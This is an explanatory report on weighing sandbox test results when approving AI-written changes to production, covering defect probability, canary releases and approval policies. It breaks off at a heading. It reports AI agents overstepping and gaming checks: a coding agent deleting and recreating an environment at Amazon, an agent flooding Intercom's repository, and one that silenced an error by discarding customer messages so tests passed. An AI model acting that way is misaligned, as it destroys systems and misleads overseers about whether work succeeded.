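# How much sandbox success should count when approving AI-written changes to production systems

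## What a sandbox result tells an approver

A sandbox is an environment where engineers try a change before it reaches production, the live system that users depend on. A mistake found in a sandbox sets its author back an hour or so, while the same mistake in production can make thousands of customers lose a day's work. Some changes pass every test and still break the live system. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), a software defect helped take Microsoft 365 down for almost 24 hours in November 2026. Both articles say Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect, partly because Microsoft ran them mostly on machines with fewer processor cores. Microsoft said that AI had no part in the outage.

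Anyone approving an AI-written change has to decide how much a clean sandbox result should count. Much of the answer is the same for human-written changes, and it comes from elementary probability and from research on software reliability that was well developed by the early 1990s.

### One change, from writing to full release

Suppose an online shop wants to show customers everything they have ever bought. An AI coding tool writes a new page and a database query that collects a customer's past orders. The engineer who set the task first runs quick automated tests on the new code alone. The change then goes to a staging environment, a sandbox that engineers have built to resemble production, with the shop's other services running and invented orders in the database. Checks there test whether the page loads, whether it lists the right orders, and whether the older pages still work. The run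 is a pass if every check succeeds.

An approver, which may be a colleague, a release manager, or an automated rule, now decides whether the change can go out. An approved change seldom reaches every customer at once. In a staged rollout, the shop releases it to growing portions of production and checks the results between steps. The first small portion, such as one server in a hundred, is called the canary. If errors or response times on the canary get worse, engineers do a rollback, returning production to the version before the change. These steps limit the blast radius, meaning how much of a system, or how many systems, one failure can affect.

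A canary can also miss a latent defect, which is a fault already released that does no harm until some condition triggers it. Such a defect can go unnoticed through the full release and months of normal running. If several systems contain the same defect, one condition can bring them all down at about the same time, which engineers call correlated failure.

Suppose the query in the shop's new page reads the whole table of orders because the AI tool didn't use an index (a lookup list that lets a database find rows quickly). The staging database holds ten thousand orders, so the query returns in a few milliseconds. Production holds two hundred million, so each request ties up the database for seconds. The change is harmful, meaning it would cause a failure in production if released, but it would pass in staging no matter how many times the shop tested it.

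The amount of data is only one of the things that can differ between the two places:

- Hardware: production machines may have more cores or less free memory, and faults of timing depend on both.
- Load: a few simulated users rarely produce the queues and collisions that thousands of real ones produce together.
- Data: invented or trimmed records lack the volume of real ones, and their oddities, such as a customer with no surname.
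- Dependencies: engineers often replace outside services, such as a card processor, with stand-ins that always answer promptly.
- Configuration: addresses, limits and feature switches usually have different values in the two places, on purpose.
- Permissions: code that runs with broad rights in the sandbox may meet a refusal in production, or may reach real customer records there.

Even careful people overlook differences between a sandbox and production. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals. The software had no need for location data, and the developer had deliberately tried to avoid the dependency. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A sandbox with normal reception would not have revealed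 the dependency, and nobody had a reason to build one without GPS reception.

### What a pass does to the odds

Call *q* the share of changes that are harmful, and call *m* the miss rate, the share of harmful changes that pass in the sandbox. Suppose for simplicity that sound changes always pass. Then the changes that pass are made up of the sound ones, a share 1 − *q* of all changes, and the harmful ones that the sandbox missed, a share *qm*. The chance that a change which has passed is harmful is

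*qm* / (1 − *q* + *qm*).

If *q* = 5%, 50 of every 1,000 changes are harmful. A sandbox with a 20% miss rate passes 10 of them along with the 950 sound changes, so the chance that a change that passes is harmful is 10 in 960, or about 1.0%. With a 60% miss rate, the sandbox passes 30 harmful changes, and the chance is 30 in 980, or about 3.1%.

The same formula is simpler in odds. Before the test the odds of harm are *q* to 1 − *q*, and after a pass they are *qm* to 1 − *q*. The pass has multiplied the odds by *m* and has done nothing else. A sandbox that misses every harmful change has *m* = 1, and its pass is worth nothing, however many checks turned green. (If sound changes sometimes fail, through unreliable tests for example, a pass is worth a little less. With one sound change in ten failing, the 3.1% becomes 3.4%.)

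| Share of changes that are harmful | Chance of harm after a pass, miss rate 20% | Miss rate 40% | Miss rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 13.0% |

In the table, the same test report leaves a 0.6% chance of harm for one author and 13% for another, so the author matters as much as the report when deciding whether to approve a change.

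Neither number appears on any dashboard, but *q* is easier to estimate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates the chance that a development method's next product will succeed after a run of successes. If an observer starts with no opinion and treats the products as independent trials, the expected chance of success after *n* successes in *n* trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For an author of software changes, eighteen sound changes in a row give an expected chance of 19/20 that the next one is sound, so *q* = 5%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the formula works only if the next product resembles the earlier ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of resemblance for software.

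The miss rate is harder to estimate, because a team learns that a harmful change got past the sandbox only when production fails. If the sandbox caught forty harmful changes last year and ten others caused outages, the team will put *m* at 20%. If fifteen more are still in production as latent defects, the true rate is 25 in 65, or 38%. Estimates from outage records therefore tend to be too low. They also come from past changes, so nobody has measured the miss rate for changes unlike those in the sandbox's record.

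### Why running the tests again stops helping

Repeating a weak test can catch some faults. For example, two processes may collide only when they start within the same millisecond, so a tenth run may catch a collision that the first nine missed. But repetition won't catch the shop's slow query. The invisible share is the share of harmful changes whose trigger never occurs in the sandbox, however often the tests run.

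Let the invisible share be *v*, and let each run miss any other harmful change with probability *r*. After *k* independent runs the miss rate is

*v* + (1 − *v*)*r*^*k*.

If *v* = 40% and *r* = one third, one run has a miss rate of 60% and, with *q* at 5%, gives the 3.1% chance of harm from before. A second passing run lowers that chance to 2.4%, and a third lowers it to 2.2%. Further runs bring it closer to 2.1% but never below, because two of every hundred changes are both harmful and invisible to the sandbox, and they pass every time alongside the ninety-five sound ones. The second run alone achieves about two thirds of the reduction possible through repetition. Improving the sandbox does much more. If the shop loaded a full-sized copy of its order table and made similar repairs until the invisible share was 20%, the floor would drop to 1.0%.

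The 2.1% floor is optimistic because it assumes that whenever a trigger occurs often enough, some check detects the failure. Ladkin makes perfect detection a condition of any statistical claim about software, including detection of failures that other failures mask. Suppose the shop's new page sometimes lists a stranger's orders, and the tests check only whether the page loads. Even if the sandbox triggers this failure, the change passes. If another 10% of harmful changes are of this kind, the floor rises to 2.6%.

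Other triggers could occur in the sandbox but practically never will. Littlewood and Strigini reproduce test data from a command and control system whose engineers tried to repair each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They attribute this to frequent faults appearing first, so that each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company with 5,000 servers would encounter each of those faults about once a year. A sandbox of five machines would take about a thousand years, so an approver can't expect sandbox testing to reveal them.

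### The rule of three and the operational profile

The formula above concerns changes, but reliability engineers usually start from a single program and ask how often it will fail, given that it has not failed yet. If it fails on each trial with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, uses this model. The chance of no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*. So if there is no failure in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, Ladkin's tables use 4.6 instead of 3.

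It takes 300 clean trials to support a claim of fewer than one failure in a hundred, and 30,000 to support a claim of fewer than one in ten thousand. For aircraft, the requirement can be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to that standard would take more than 114,000 years, even with ten copies running at once. The number of trials is rarely the obstacle for ordinary software such as a web shop, which doesn't need that level of reliability and whose engineers can send 30,000 requests to a page within an hour.

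The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same forty tests a hundred times gives forty trials with some variation in timing, not four thousand. To describe real use, John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, proposed that developers write an operational profile, which is a complete list of the operations that users ask of a system, with the probability of each. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends using the profile to decide where testing effort should go. The profile of an example phone service in Musa's (1999) slides includes voice calls that somebody answers, with a probability of 0.18, voice calls that nobody answers, with 0.17 (both for customers without a pager), and fax calls, with 0.15.

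Suppose a tester of that service places 3,000 voice calls without a failure and sends no faxes. The rule of three gives a failure rate below 0.1%, which is right for voice calls. If every fax fails, the service fails on 15% of real demands, 150 times the bound. The bound doesn't apply to the service as a whole because the test left out faxes.

Even when new inputs closely match past ones, a record of past operation can miss failures. Ladkin describes critical software with a hidden maintenance mode that one particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode, the software routinely fails at its proper job. The maintainer's operating record will usually contain no example of this mode. A new customer whose inputs match that record, except that they occasionally include this combination, will see failures that do not appear in the record.

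In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic about applying results from a test environment to the real one. They held that reliability belongs to a program in a particular environment, and there was no method for converting a figure from one environment to another. Passing a test under a heavier load does not show that software will work under a normal one, as it would for a bridge, because software fails on particular combinations of events, and a heavier load may not include a combination that occurs under a lighter one. Strigini later helped work out a case in which passing a harder test does support a conclusion about normal use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, divide the demands on a system into types. Testers keep the mixture within each type as it is in real use, but raise the share of the types on which the system fails most.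 The overall failure rate in the test is then at least as high as in real use, so a good test result is a cautious estimate. Testers must know which types the system fails on most, and Salako and colleagues assign a probability to the possibility that testers get this wrong.

An approver can also apply the rule of three without *q* and *m* by counting releases instead of requests. If 300 changes in a row have passed the sandbox, gone to production and caused no failure, the chance of harm after a pass is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't hold if even one of the 300 caused a failure, and this count misses latent defects too. The bound applies only if the next change is of the same kind as the 300, which an approver will doubt when the author or the type of work has just changed.

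### How much of the old version's record carries over

An approver usually has evidence besides the test result. For example, the version now in production may have run for a year without trouble, and the change may touch only forty lines of it. That history matters a great deal because short tests are very weak evidence on their own. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior opinion, after watching a program run for some length of time without failure, should give it only an even chance of lasting that long again. By that reasoning, an hour with a healthy canary justifies only even odds on the next hour. If an approver is more confident than that, most of the confidence came from something other than the test.

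Strict safety standards do not let developers use a system's operating record as evidence for a changed version. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this is too strict. They concede that a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but they argue that this is rare and that the old record remains relevant, only somewhat less so than before. It is hard to determine how much less relevant the record becomes.

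One answer is to work out the worst case. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system with a known failure rate *p* per demand and a replacement that the assessor believes, with confidence *c*, to be no worse. Before any testing of the replacement, its expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − *c*(1 − *p*).

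If the old system fails once in a thousand demands and the assessor is 99% confident that the replacement is no worse, the upper bound on the replacement's chance of failure is 1.1% per demand, eleven times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt, because the bound assumes that a replacement worse than the old system fails every time. A handful of clean sandbox runs is enough to make constant failure implausible, at least under the conditions the sandbox reproduces. But those few runs are almost no evidence against milder, rarer failures.

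Littlewood and colleagues also show that even an assessor who is certain the new system is more reliable should not use the old system's record as the starting belief for the new one, because the predictions after clean tests will be too optimistic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old system fails on every request and a 90% chance that it never fails. The new system has a 10% chance of a fault that makes it fail on one request in a hundred, and otherwise never fails, so it is clearly better. After a hundred clean requests, an assessor who started from the old beliefs would conclude that the new system cannot fail. But a new system with the fault gets through a hundred requests without failing 37% of the time, so there is still about a 4% chance that it has the fault.

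The same thing can happen with authors. If 10% of one author's changes are harmful and the sandbox misses a tenth of those, a change that passes has a 1.1% chance of being harmful. If only 5% of a second author's changes are harmful, but they are subtler and the sandbox misses 40% of them, a change that passes has a 2.1% chance of being harmful. The approver therefore takes on more risk with the second author, even though the lower rate of test failures would look like an improvement.

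In later work, called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor doesn't have to state a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may not be independent, as is the case for most sandbox runs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case values for the probability that software will go on running without failure. Teams that release many times a day are unlikely to do these calculations for each change, but they can still usefully reason in the same order, considering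 first how much the old record supports, then how likely it is that the change made things worse, and only then what the sandbox run adds.

### Code, configuration and infrastructure

The miss rate also depends on the kind of change. Sandboxes work best for program code, because engineers can run the same package in the sandbox and then in production, so only the environment differs. Code changes are also usually simple to roll back, unless the new code has already altered stored data.

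Configuration changes alter settings that a program reads, such as a time limit, a memory allowance, a database address, or a switch that turns a feature on. Many of these settings have different values in the sandbox by design, so a test there may show that the program accepts a setting of that form without showing whether the production value is right. For example, a test in staging cannot show that a limit of 200 connections is too low for Monday morning if staging never has more than ten. Some companies also send configuration changes to every machine within seconds, skipping the stages they require for code, so there is no canary to catch an error. Even a one-line configuration change can have a large blast radius.

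Infrastructure changes create, alter or remove the machines, networks, databases and access rights that programs depend on. Engineers often describe the arrangement they want in files, and a tool works out the steps. Before approval, the tool can do a dry run, which compares the files with its record of what exists and lists what it would do: add two servers, replace one database, delete one network rule. An approver who reads this list will notice that a database is about to disappear, which may be the worst thing that could happen. But a dry run shows the planned actions, not their effects. "Delete one network rule" looks the same whether the rule has been idle for years or carries every payment the shop takes. The list also won't show that the cloud provider will refuse the second server for lack of quota, leaving the job half done.

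A team that counts a clean dry run as a pass should therefore give it a separate miss rate, much higher than the rate for a test in which the new setup carried traffic. Engineers can get closer to such a test by building the setup in a separate test account, though that account will have its own quotas, permissions and data. Rollback also offers less protection here. The tool can restore a network rule in seconds, but a deleted database that it recreates will be empty until somebody restores a backup.

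## Three policies for approving AI-written changes

Teams have to approve or refuse changes without knowing the miss rate of their own sandbox very well. Engineers do this in roughly three ways. Some let automated checks approve routine changes and send only the rest to a colleague. Others think checks before release can't show very much, so they approve fairly freely, release to a few users at a time, and make sure they can undo a mistake within minutes. A third group wants a named person to approve each change and answer for it afterwards.

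Hardly any company follows only one of these policies. The disagreement is over which safeguard to trust when there isn't time for all of them, and it has intensified because AI produces changes faster than people can read them.

### The sandbox decides

At Intercom, a customer-service software company that is renaming itself Fin, engineers submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that needs approval before the change joins the main code. By April 2026, AI agents were driving over 93% of these pull requests, and Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that an AI reviewer approved over 19% of them with no human reviewer involved.

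Intercom's argument starts with the weaknesses of human review. If an AI agent can write a working change in minutes and a colleague takes a day to read it, either the queue grows or the colleague approves the change after a glance. A proper review means checking, among other things, that the description makes sense, the code does what the description claims, the logic is right, and nothing will run slowly. Few people have the time or breadth of knowledge to do all that for every change, but an AI reviewer can attempt it every time. When Intercom tried its AI reviewer on old pull requests, the reviewer marked a one-line wording change as wrong. The engineers thought this was a false alarm until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

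The reviewer is a program named Shrek, which starts work when an engineer opens a pull request. Several AI agents each do one job, such as judging the description, comparing it with the code, or looking for safety problems and logic errors. A fixed rule also limits the size of the change. After the merge, the pipeline described in Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026) runs the test suite, usually in under five minutes. Meanwhile, the new version goes to a pre-production environment, a sandbox that has no customer traffic but is connected to Intercom's real databases. Automated checks there confirm that the application starts and that a browser can carry out important tasks, such as editing a workflow. If any check fails, the release stops. Otherwise the change is running in production an average of 12 minutes after the merge.

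Intercom's routine approvals depend on an AI's reading of the change and a pass in a fairly good sandbox. The sandbox connects to real databases, which removes one of the largest differences between it and production. The online shop's slow query would be slow there too, if one of the browser checks opened the page.

Much of the safety comes from limits on what the reviewer can approve. In DX's talk *Doubling the productivity of your engineering team using AI*, Brian Scanlan, a senior engineer at Intercom, said the reviewer refuses large changes and changes without a test, and leaves heavily used code and critical database transactions to people. Fin's *Webinar Q&A* adds that each code repository has its own criteria for which areas need an engineer, and that anything the reviewer doesn't approve goes to human review. In the webinar itself, Fin engineers said the size limit for their main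 repository was 150 lines, and their dashboard showed that the reviewer had rated only 36% of pull requests there as safe. Intercom's chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, writes in Fin's *2×* that 86% of automatically approved changes had 20 lines or fewer. The company had started with its lowest-risk work, such as small bug fixes and the removal of old feature switches.

Curran's most favorable figure for the policy is a 35% fall in downtime from breaking code changes over 11 months, while the number of deployments doubled. Automatic approval can't have contributed much to the fall, because it was only a few weeks old. Curran attributes the fall to AI taking over the mechanical parts of coding, which left engineers with more attention for design. Luck may also have helped, since downtime totals tend to depend on a few long outages.

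Intercom's engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to back-end code and 5.39% of human-written ones. This comparison has a different problem, because it separates changes by who wrote them, while the claim at issue is about who approved them. Also, if agents were already writing most changes, the ones people still wrote by hand may well have been the more difficult ones.

The direct evidence about approval is thinner. Intercom's pilot covered a little over 100 AI-approved changes, and engineers reverted none of them. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true revert rate of nearly 3%. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports 500 AI-approved changes at the software company Customer.io without a production incident. The same rule gives an upper bound of about 0.6%. At that rate, a team that approved 100 such changes every working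 day would release about three harmful ones a week. The incident count would also miss any latent defects among the 500. These are decent results for the changes that an AI reviewer approves, but they are very weak evidence about the rest.

Scanlan told the DX audience that people graded the reviewer's decisions on a sample of pull requests, and that Intercom considered the reviewer ready once it matched the human decision in the "upper 90s" per cent of cases. That standard is strange given Intercom's complaint that human review was weak, because a reviewer that agrees with people will also miss what people miss. Intercom has since built a better test, a set of old pull requests with confirmed problems, on which it reruns the reviewer whenever it changes the instructions or the model. When the Fin team tried a newer version of Claude on its test set, two of the agents got worse, including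 the one that checks safety, and the team kept the old model for them. Most of its other recent comparisons were inconclusive because the set was still too small.

The main trouble with the policy is that a clean record is good evidence only about the kind of change that produced it. Intercom was aiming to have AI approve more than half of all changes, and Scanlan expects engineers to shape their work so that the reviewer will approve it. Some of this shaping is healthy, because small changes are easier to understand and roll back. But an engineer or an AI agent can split a risky 600-line change into thirty 20-line pieces, and the risk may not be visible in any single piece. An approver can't learn much about those thirty pieces from a record built on ordinary small fixes.

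Supporters can reply that the pieces go live one at a time, so if the eleventh breaks something, engineers know where to look. This seems right for faults that appear at once, but it doesn't help with a fault that needs all thirty pieces or one that appears only under heavy traffic. Intercom concedes much of this. It says that most of its largest outages came from infrastructure problems, unexpected customer behaviour and failures at other companies, none of which a review of product code would have caught. It also tells its engineers that passing tests is not enough, and that they must watch their change go live and be ready to roll it back.

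### Production decides

Intercom writes that "staging is a simulation, but production is reality." Some engineers go further and say that every release is a test. According to Increment's *I test in prod*, each deployment combines a version of the code with an environment, an infrastructure and a time of day, and that combination will never occur again. A sandbox can run the same code, but it can't fully reproduce the live system, which includes its users, its queues, the programs sharing its hardware and the people who operate it.

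Charity Majors, a co-founder of Honeycomb, applies the idea to AI in Heavybit's *The System Is More Than the Code*. As AI makes code easy to discard and regenerate, she thinks that what will last is the architecture, the promises made to users, and how the system behaves in production, which remains the ultimate source of truth. Honeycomb sells tools for observing live systems, so she has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If a sandbox misses 40% of harmful changes, those changes will surface in production, and the remaining choice is how many users they affect and for how long.

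On this view, an approver should worry less about whether a change is correct and more about how far it can spread and how quickly it can be undone. Slack found that manual processes for making changes had slowed its work and lowered morale. It had also heard from customers that an interruption was only a "blip" for about 10 minutes and became more disruptive after that. So it set goals for reducing how long bad deployments affect customers. This approach suits AI-written code because an engineer can undo a change without understanding it. Dauginis and Chen make a similar case in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, based on CloudKitchens, where over 80% of service releases go through a canary. They had not yet seen AI lower code quality, which they credit to careful human inspection, but they expect companies to want something lighter if the share of AI-written code keeps growing.

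The standard method is the canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on site reliability, lists three requirements: a way to send the change to part of the service, a way to judge whether that part is good or bad, and a way to use that judgement in the rest of the release. Engineers usually compare the changed part, called the canary, with a control group of servers that still run the old version, and check whether the canary is meaningfully worse. Without the control group, they could reject a good change because of an unrelated problem, such as a slowdown at the card processor.

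Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. The estimate appears in Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, a post promoting canary software that Google developed with Netflix, so it is unlikely to be too low. Even by this estimate, canary releases would fail to prevent three quarters of Waze's incidents.

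### How long a canary has to run

Elementary probability explains some of the remainder. Suppose a fault makes one request in 10,000 fail. Inverting the rule of three, a canary needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once. How long that takes depends on traffic. In the table, the busy service handles 1,000 requests a second and the quiet one handles a million a day, and each sends 1% of its requests to its canary.

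| How often the fault strikes | Canary requests needed | Time on the busy service | Time on the quiet service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | 300 | 30 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 minutes | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3.5 days | 300 days |

The top rows are the best argument for the policy, because a canary finds a frequent fault almost at once, with very little harm to users. Even a fault that occurs in one request in 10,000 would affect only about three requests during those 50 minutes on the busy service, compared with about 300 if the change had gone to everybody. The policy works less well for the quiet service, because few teams would hold a change for three days, let alone 300.

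Engineers also have to distinguish failures caused by the new fault from those the service normally has. If one request in 1,000 fails on the old version, the canary's 30,000 requests will contain about 30 ordinary failures, give or take five or six, and the new fault adds only about three. To tell 11 failures per 10,000 from the usual 10, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of catching the fault, a canary needs about 1.1 million requests, even if the engineers know the normal rate exactly. Collecting that many takes the busy service 31 hours and the quiet one nearly four months.

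Engineers can do better by sorting failures by kind, since a new error message stands out even if it appears only once. But this adds measurements, and New Relic, which sells monitoring software, describes a trade-off between a canary's length, its size, and the number of measurements. A longer canary gives better data but slows releases, and a larger one represents users better but harms more of them if the change is bad. More measurements can make the verdict more accurate, but they also add noise. If a team checks twenty unrelated measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of good releases will set off at least one. Engineers who often see false alarms will start to ignore alarms, which is presumably part of why Google says a canary process should recognise good releases as well as bad ones.

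The arithmetic assumes that the fault affects requests at random. If it instead affects only one customer out of 10,000, and the canary serves a fixed 1% of customers, there is a 99% chance that the canary doesn't serve that customer, and running it for another week won't change that.

A staged rollout can also miss faults that appear only when enough servers have changed. For example, a service might run on 100 servers, each holding 50 connections to a database that allows 8,000. The service uses 5,000 connections in total. An AI tool then rewrites the connection code so that each changed server holds 100. The total is 5,050 with one server changed, 5,500 with ten, and 7,500 with fifty. A rollout that goes from 1 server to 10 to 50 to all 100 would pass the first three checks and fail during the last step, when the 61st server changes.

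A fault that only a later shift in load can trigger has no chance of appearing during the canary, so no number of canary requests will reveal it. For example, a change released on a quiet Tuesday may contain a flaw that needs the traffic of a holiday sale to trigger it. The canary and the full release will both look clean until the sale. The sandbox lacked the heavy load too, so for this kind of fault an approver can't rely on one check to catch what the other misses.

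Fast rollback has a similar weakness. If key metrics such as the rate of new messages drop just after a release, Intercom automatically returns production to the version that was running 20 minutes earlier. This works very well for faults that appear at once, and recovery often begins before an engineer has answered the alert. But a fault that takes an hour to appear will be in the earlier version too, and an engineer then has to find the change that caused it among the twenty or so deployments that Intercom makes in an hour.

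A rollback also can't undo some harm. If the shop's new page shows one customer another customer's orders, a canary limits the leak to a few people, but their orders have already been seen. A change that deletes a database can't be tried on a small portion of customers first. Supporters of the policy can answer that such changes are a minority, and that engineers can often make them reversible, for example by hiding records for a month before deleting them. Engineers can also test new code on real traffic without affecting anyone. When Intercom's engineers rewrite code that should behave exactly as before, they sometimes run the new code beside the old, compare the results and timings, and show customers only the old code's answer. This works well for calculations but not for code whose whole purpose is to delete or send something, which most people would want somebody to check beforehand.

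### A person decides

GitHub's advice on AI-assisted review is to use tests and AI to find bugs and inconsistencies, and to rely on other developers to review architecture and consistency with business goals and the organisation's values. Tests can show that a change works, but somebody has to decide whether it is a good idea. Human approval also makes someone responsible for the change, who can explain the decision afterwards and has a reason to refuse when unsure.

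People usually cite an Amazon incident that has two rather different versions. According to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report, a customer-facing system at Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make some changes, and Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times counted at least two such outages that month. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the information came from four unnamed people and that Amazon never made its internal report public.

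Amazon responded with what GeekWire called an unusually pointed rebuttal. It said the interruption was brief, without giving its length, and affected only a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon attributed the event to user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the claim of a second event entirely false. Gizmodo granted that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that an AI agent made it in this case.

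Both accounts of the cause can be true. The misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, and the agent's choice explains why it happened. For an approver it matters more that apparently nothing required a second person to look. "Delete and recreate the environment" is an instruction that most colleagues would question on reading it, and one of the safeguards that Amazon added afterwards was mandatory peer review for production access. (That wording covers access, and leaves open whether a colleague must read each change.)

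Intercom had a similar near miss, which Fin calls its biggest scare so far. A confused agent pushed hundreds of thousands of changes to the company's main repository, until engineers couldn't use it and GitHub staff had to repair it. A rule about approving pull requests does little in cases like these, because the agent already had the power to act.

The argument about Amazon resumed in March 2026, after outages on its retail site. The Financial Times again linked a run of incidents to AI-assisted changes, and reported that less senior engineers would now need senior sign-off for such changes. Amazon disputed that there was a new sign-off rule, and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, a rule requiring senior sign-off on AI-written code would have applied to none of these incidents. The rule the newspaper reported would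 mean that Amazon considered the problem serious enough to use its most experienced engineers' time on it. Without a public incident report, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate, so the case is weak evidence about AI-written code in particular. It is better evidence that agents with broad permissions need a person or some other safeguard between them and production.

A reviewer normally reads a diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, and can spot mistakes there that sandbox tests miss. Scanlan told the DX audience about interns who asked an AI agent to fix an error caused by a custom emoji in a chat message. The agent stopped the error by discarding any message that contained a custom emoji. A test that looked only for the error would pass, but anybody reading the diff could see that the program now threw away customers' messages.

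A reviewer can also use knowledge that isn't in the sandbox. Someone who knows that production holds two hundred million orders may spot the missing index in the shop's query, which staging will never reveal. Honeycomb describes a review in which an automated reviewer claimed that an AI-written optimisation had a serious timing fault. Ian Wilkes, the human reviewer, rejected the claim because he knew the data store held only directory names, so the fault couldn't occur. But he disliked the change for other reasons. Over three rounds he asked for thorough testing and said he would be fine with the original, slower method. The company eventually released a simpler version. A sandbox can't suggest an alternative, because it can only pass or fail the version it receives.

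AI can do some of this review. In the Fin webinar, Scanlan slipped a bad logging line into some of Intercom's busiest code without mentioning it in the description. The AI reviewer refused the change, noting both the omission and the errors the line might cause. There is also much that neither humans nor AI can learn from a diff, such as how a system behaves under ten times its normal load. So human reviewers seem to have the biggest advantage in judging a change's purpose and in knowing unwritten facts about the production system, and that advantage shrinks as teams write those facts down for the AI.

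Critics say that most reviewers aren't using this advantage. After the AI had refused his bad logging line, Scanlan remarked that he only needed a human to approve it. Vercel, a company that runs websites for developers, found that colleagues had merged a large share of its pull requests without a single comment. It concluded that most changes in a mature codebase need only a check that they work, which AI can do well, and that people should save their effort for agreeing on what to build and how. In Vercel's largest repository, 58% of pull requests now merge without human review. Intercom says that people had reviewed and approved every past product change that caused an outage.

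These facts are weaker evidence than they seem. If 5% of changes are harmful, even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to stop in the other 95%, so many silent approvals are to be expected. And where people review every change, every harmful change that got through will have been reviewed, whatever share the reviewers stopped. These counts also leave out the changes that reviewers turned back and the care that authors take because a colleague will read their work. Still, it would be hard to argue that a person must read every twenty-line fix. There is a good case for a narrower policy that requires human review where the blast radius is large or a rollback won't undo the harm.

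It also matters which person is involved. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change remains accountable for it, even when the AI approved it. Often that engineer's own agent wrote the change, and the engineer may share its misunderstanding of the task. Peer review adds someone who didn't start from the same idea.

### Where the policies part

All sides accept that sandboxes miss some harmful changes, but they disagree about which ones and how many. If most serious outages come from mistakes that a fuller test would have exposed, a team should improve its sandbox and then trust it more. If most come from conditions that exist only in production, such as real load or another company's failure, the team should spend its money on canaries and rollback, though a canary will also miss conditions that arise after it ends. Reports on outages at companies that tested before release are the obvious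 place to find out which cause is more common.

A special sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes makes sense only if those changes, or the people who submit them, are different in some way. A team that lets the sandbox decide assumes that its sandbox catches AI mistakes about as well as it caught human ones. Amazon makes a similar assumption about the tool when it says its incident could have happened with any tool.

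Even if each change is as safe as before, making more changes causes more outages. If 1% of the changes that pass the sandbox cause an outage, ten changes a day produce one about every ten days, and a hundred a day produce about one a day. Canaries can keep each outage small, but human reviewers have less time for each change as the number grows. If the same AI model writes a change, writes its tests and then reviews it, one misunderstanding can get past every check, and the same faulty pattern may turn up in many systems at once. The reviewer at Fin uses both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which should help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

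AI may also make sandbox tests more reliable. If it can build realistic copies of the services that production depends on, or try thousands of cases that no engineer would have thought of, the miss rate will fall and teams could reasonably rely on sandbox results to approve much more than twenty-line fixes. But an AI that misunderstands how the card processor behaves may build the same mistake into both the change and the copy of the card processor, and then the faulty change will pass.

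## Four outages that testing before release did not catch

After a large outage, some operators publish a postmortem, an account of what failed and why. Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have each published one about a failure that their tests had missed. The four postmortems help with the choice between a fuller sandbox and better canaries, because they are detailed enough to answer five questions: what changed, what the company had tested, how production differed, whether an affordable sandbox could have shown the fault, and whether a staged rollout did show it. (They can't show how common each kind of failure is, since companies write most about their worst outages.)

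Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause of its outage, and the other three companies explain theirs without it. So these cases are evidence about sandboxes, not about AI as an author. The same checks would have had the same gaps if AI had written the changes.

### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

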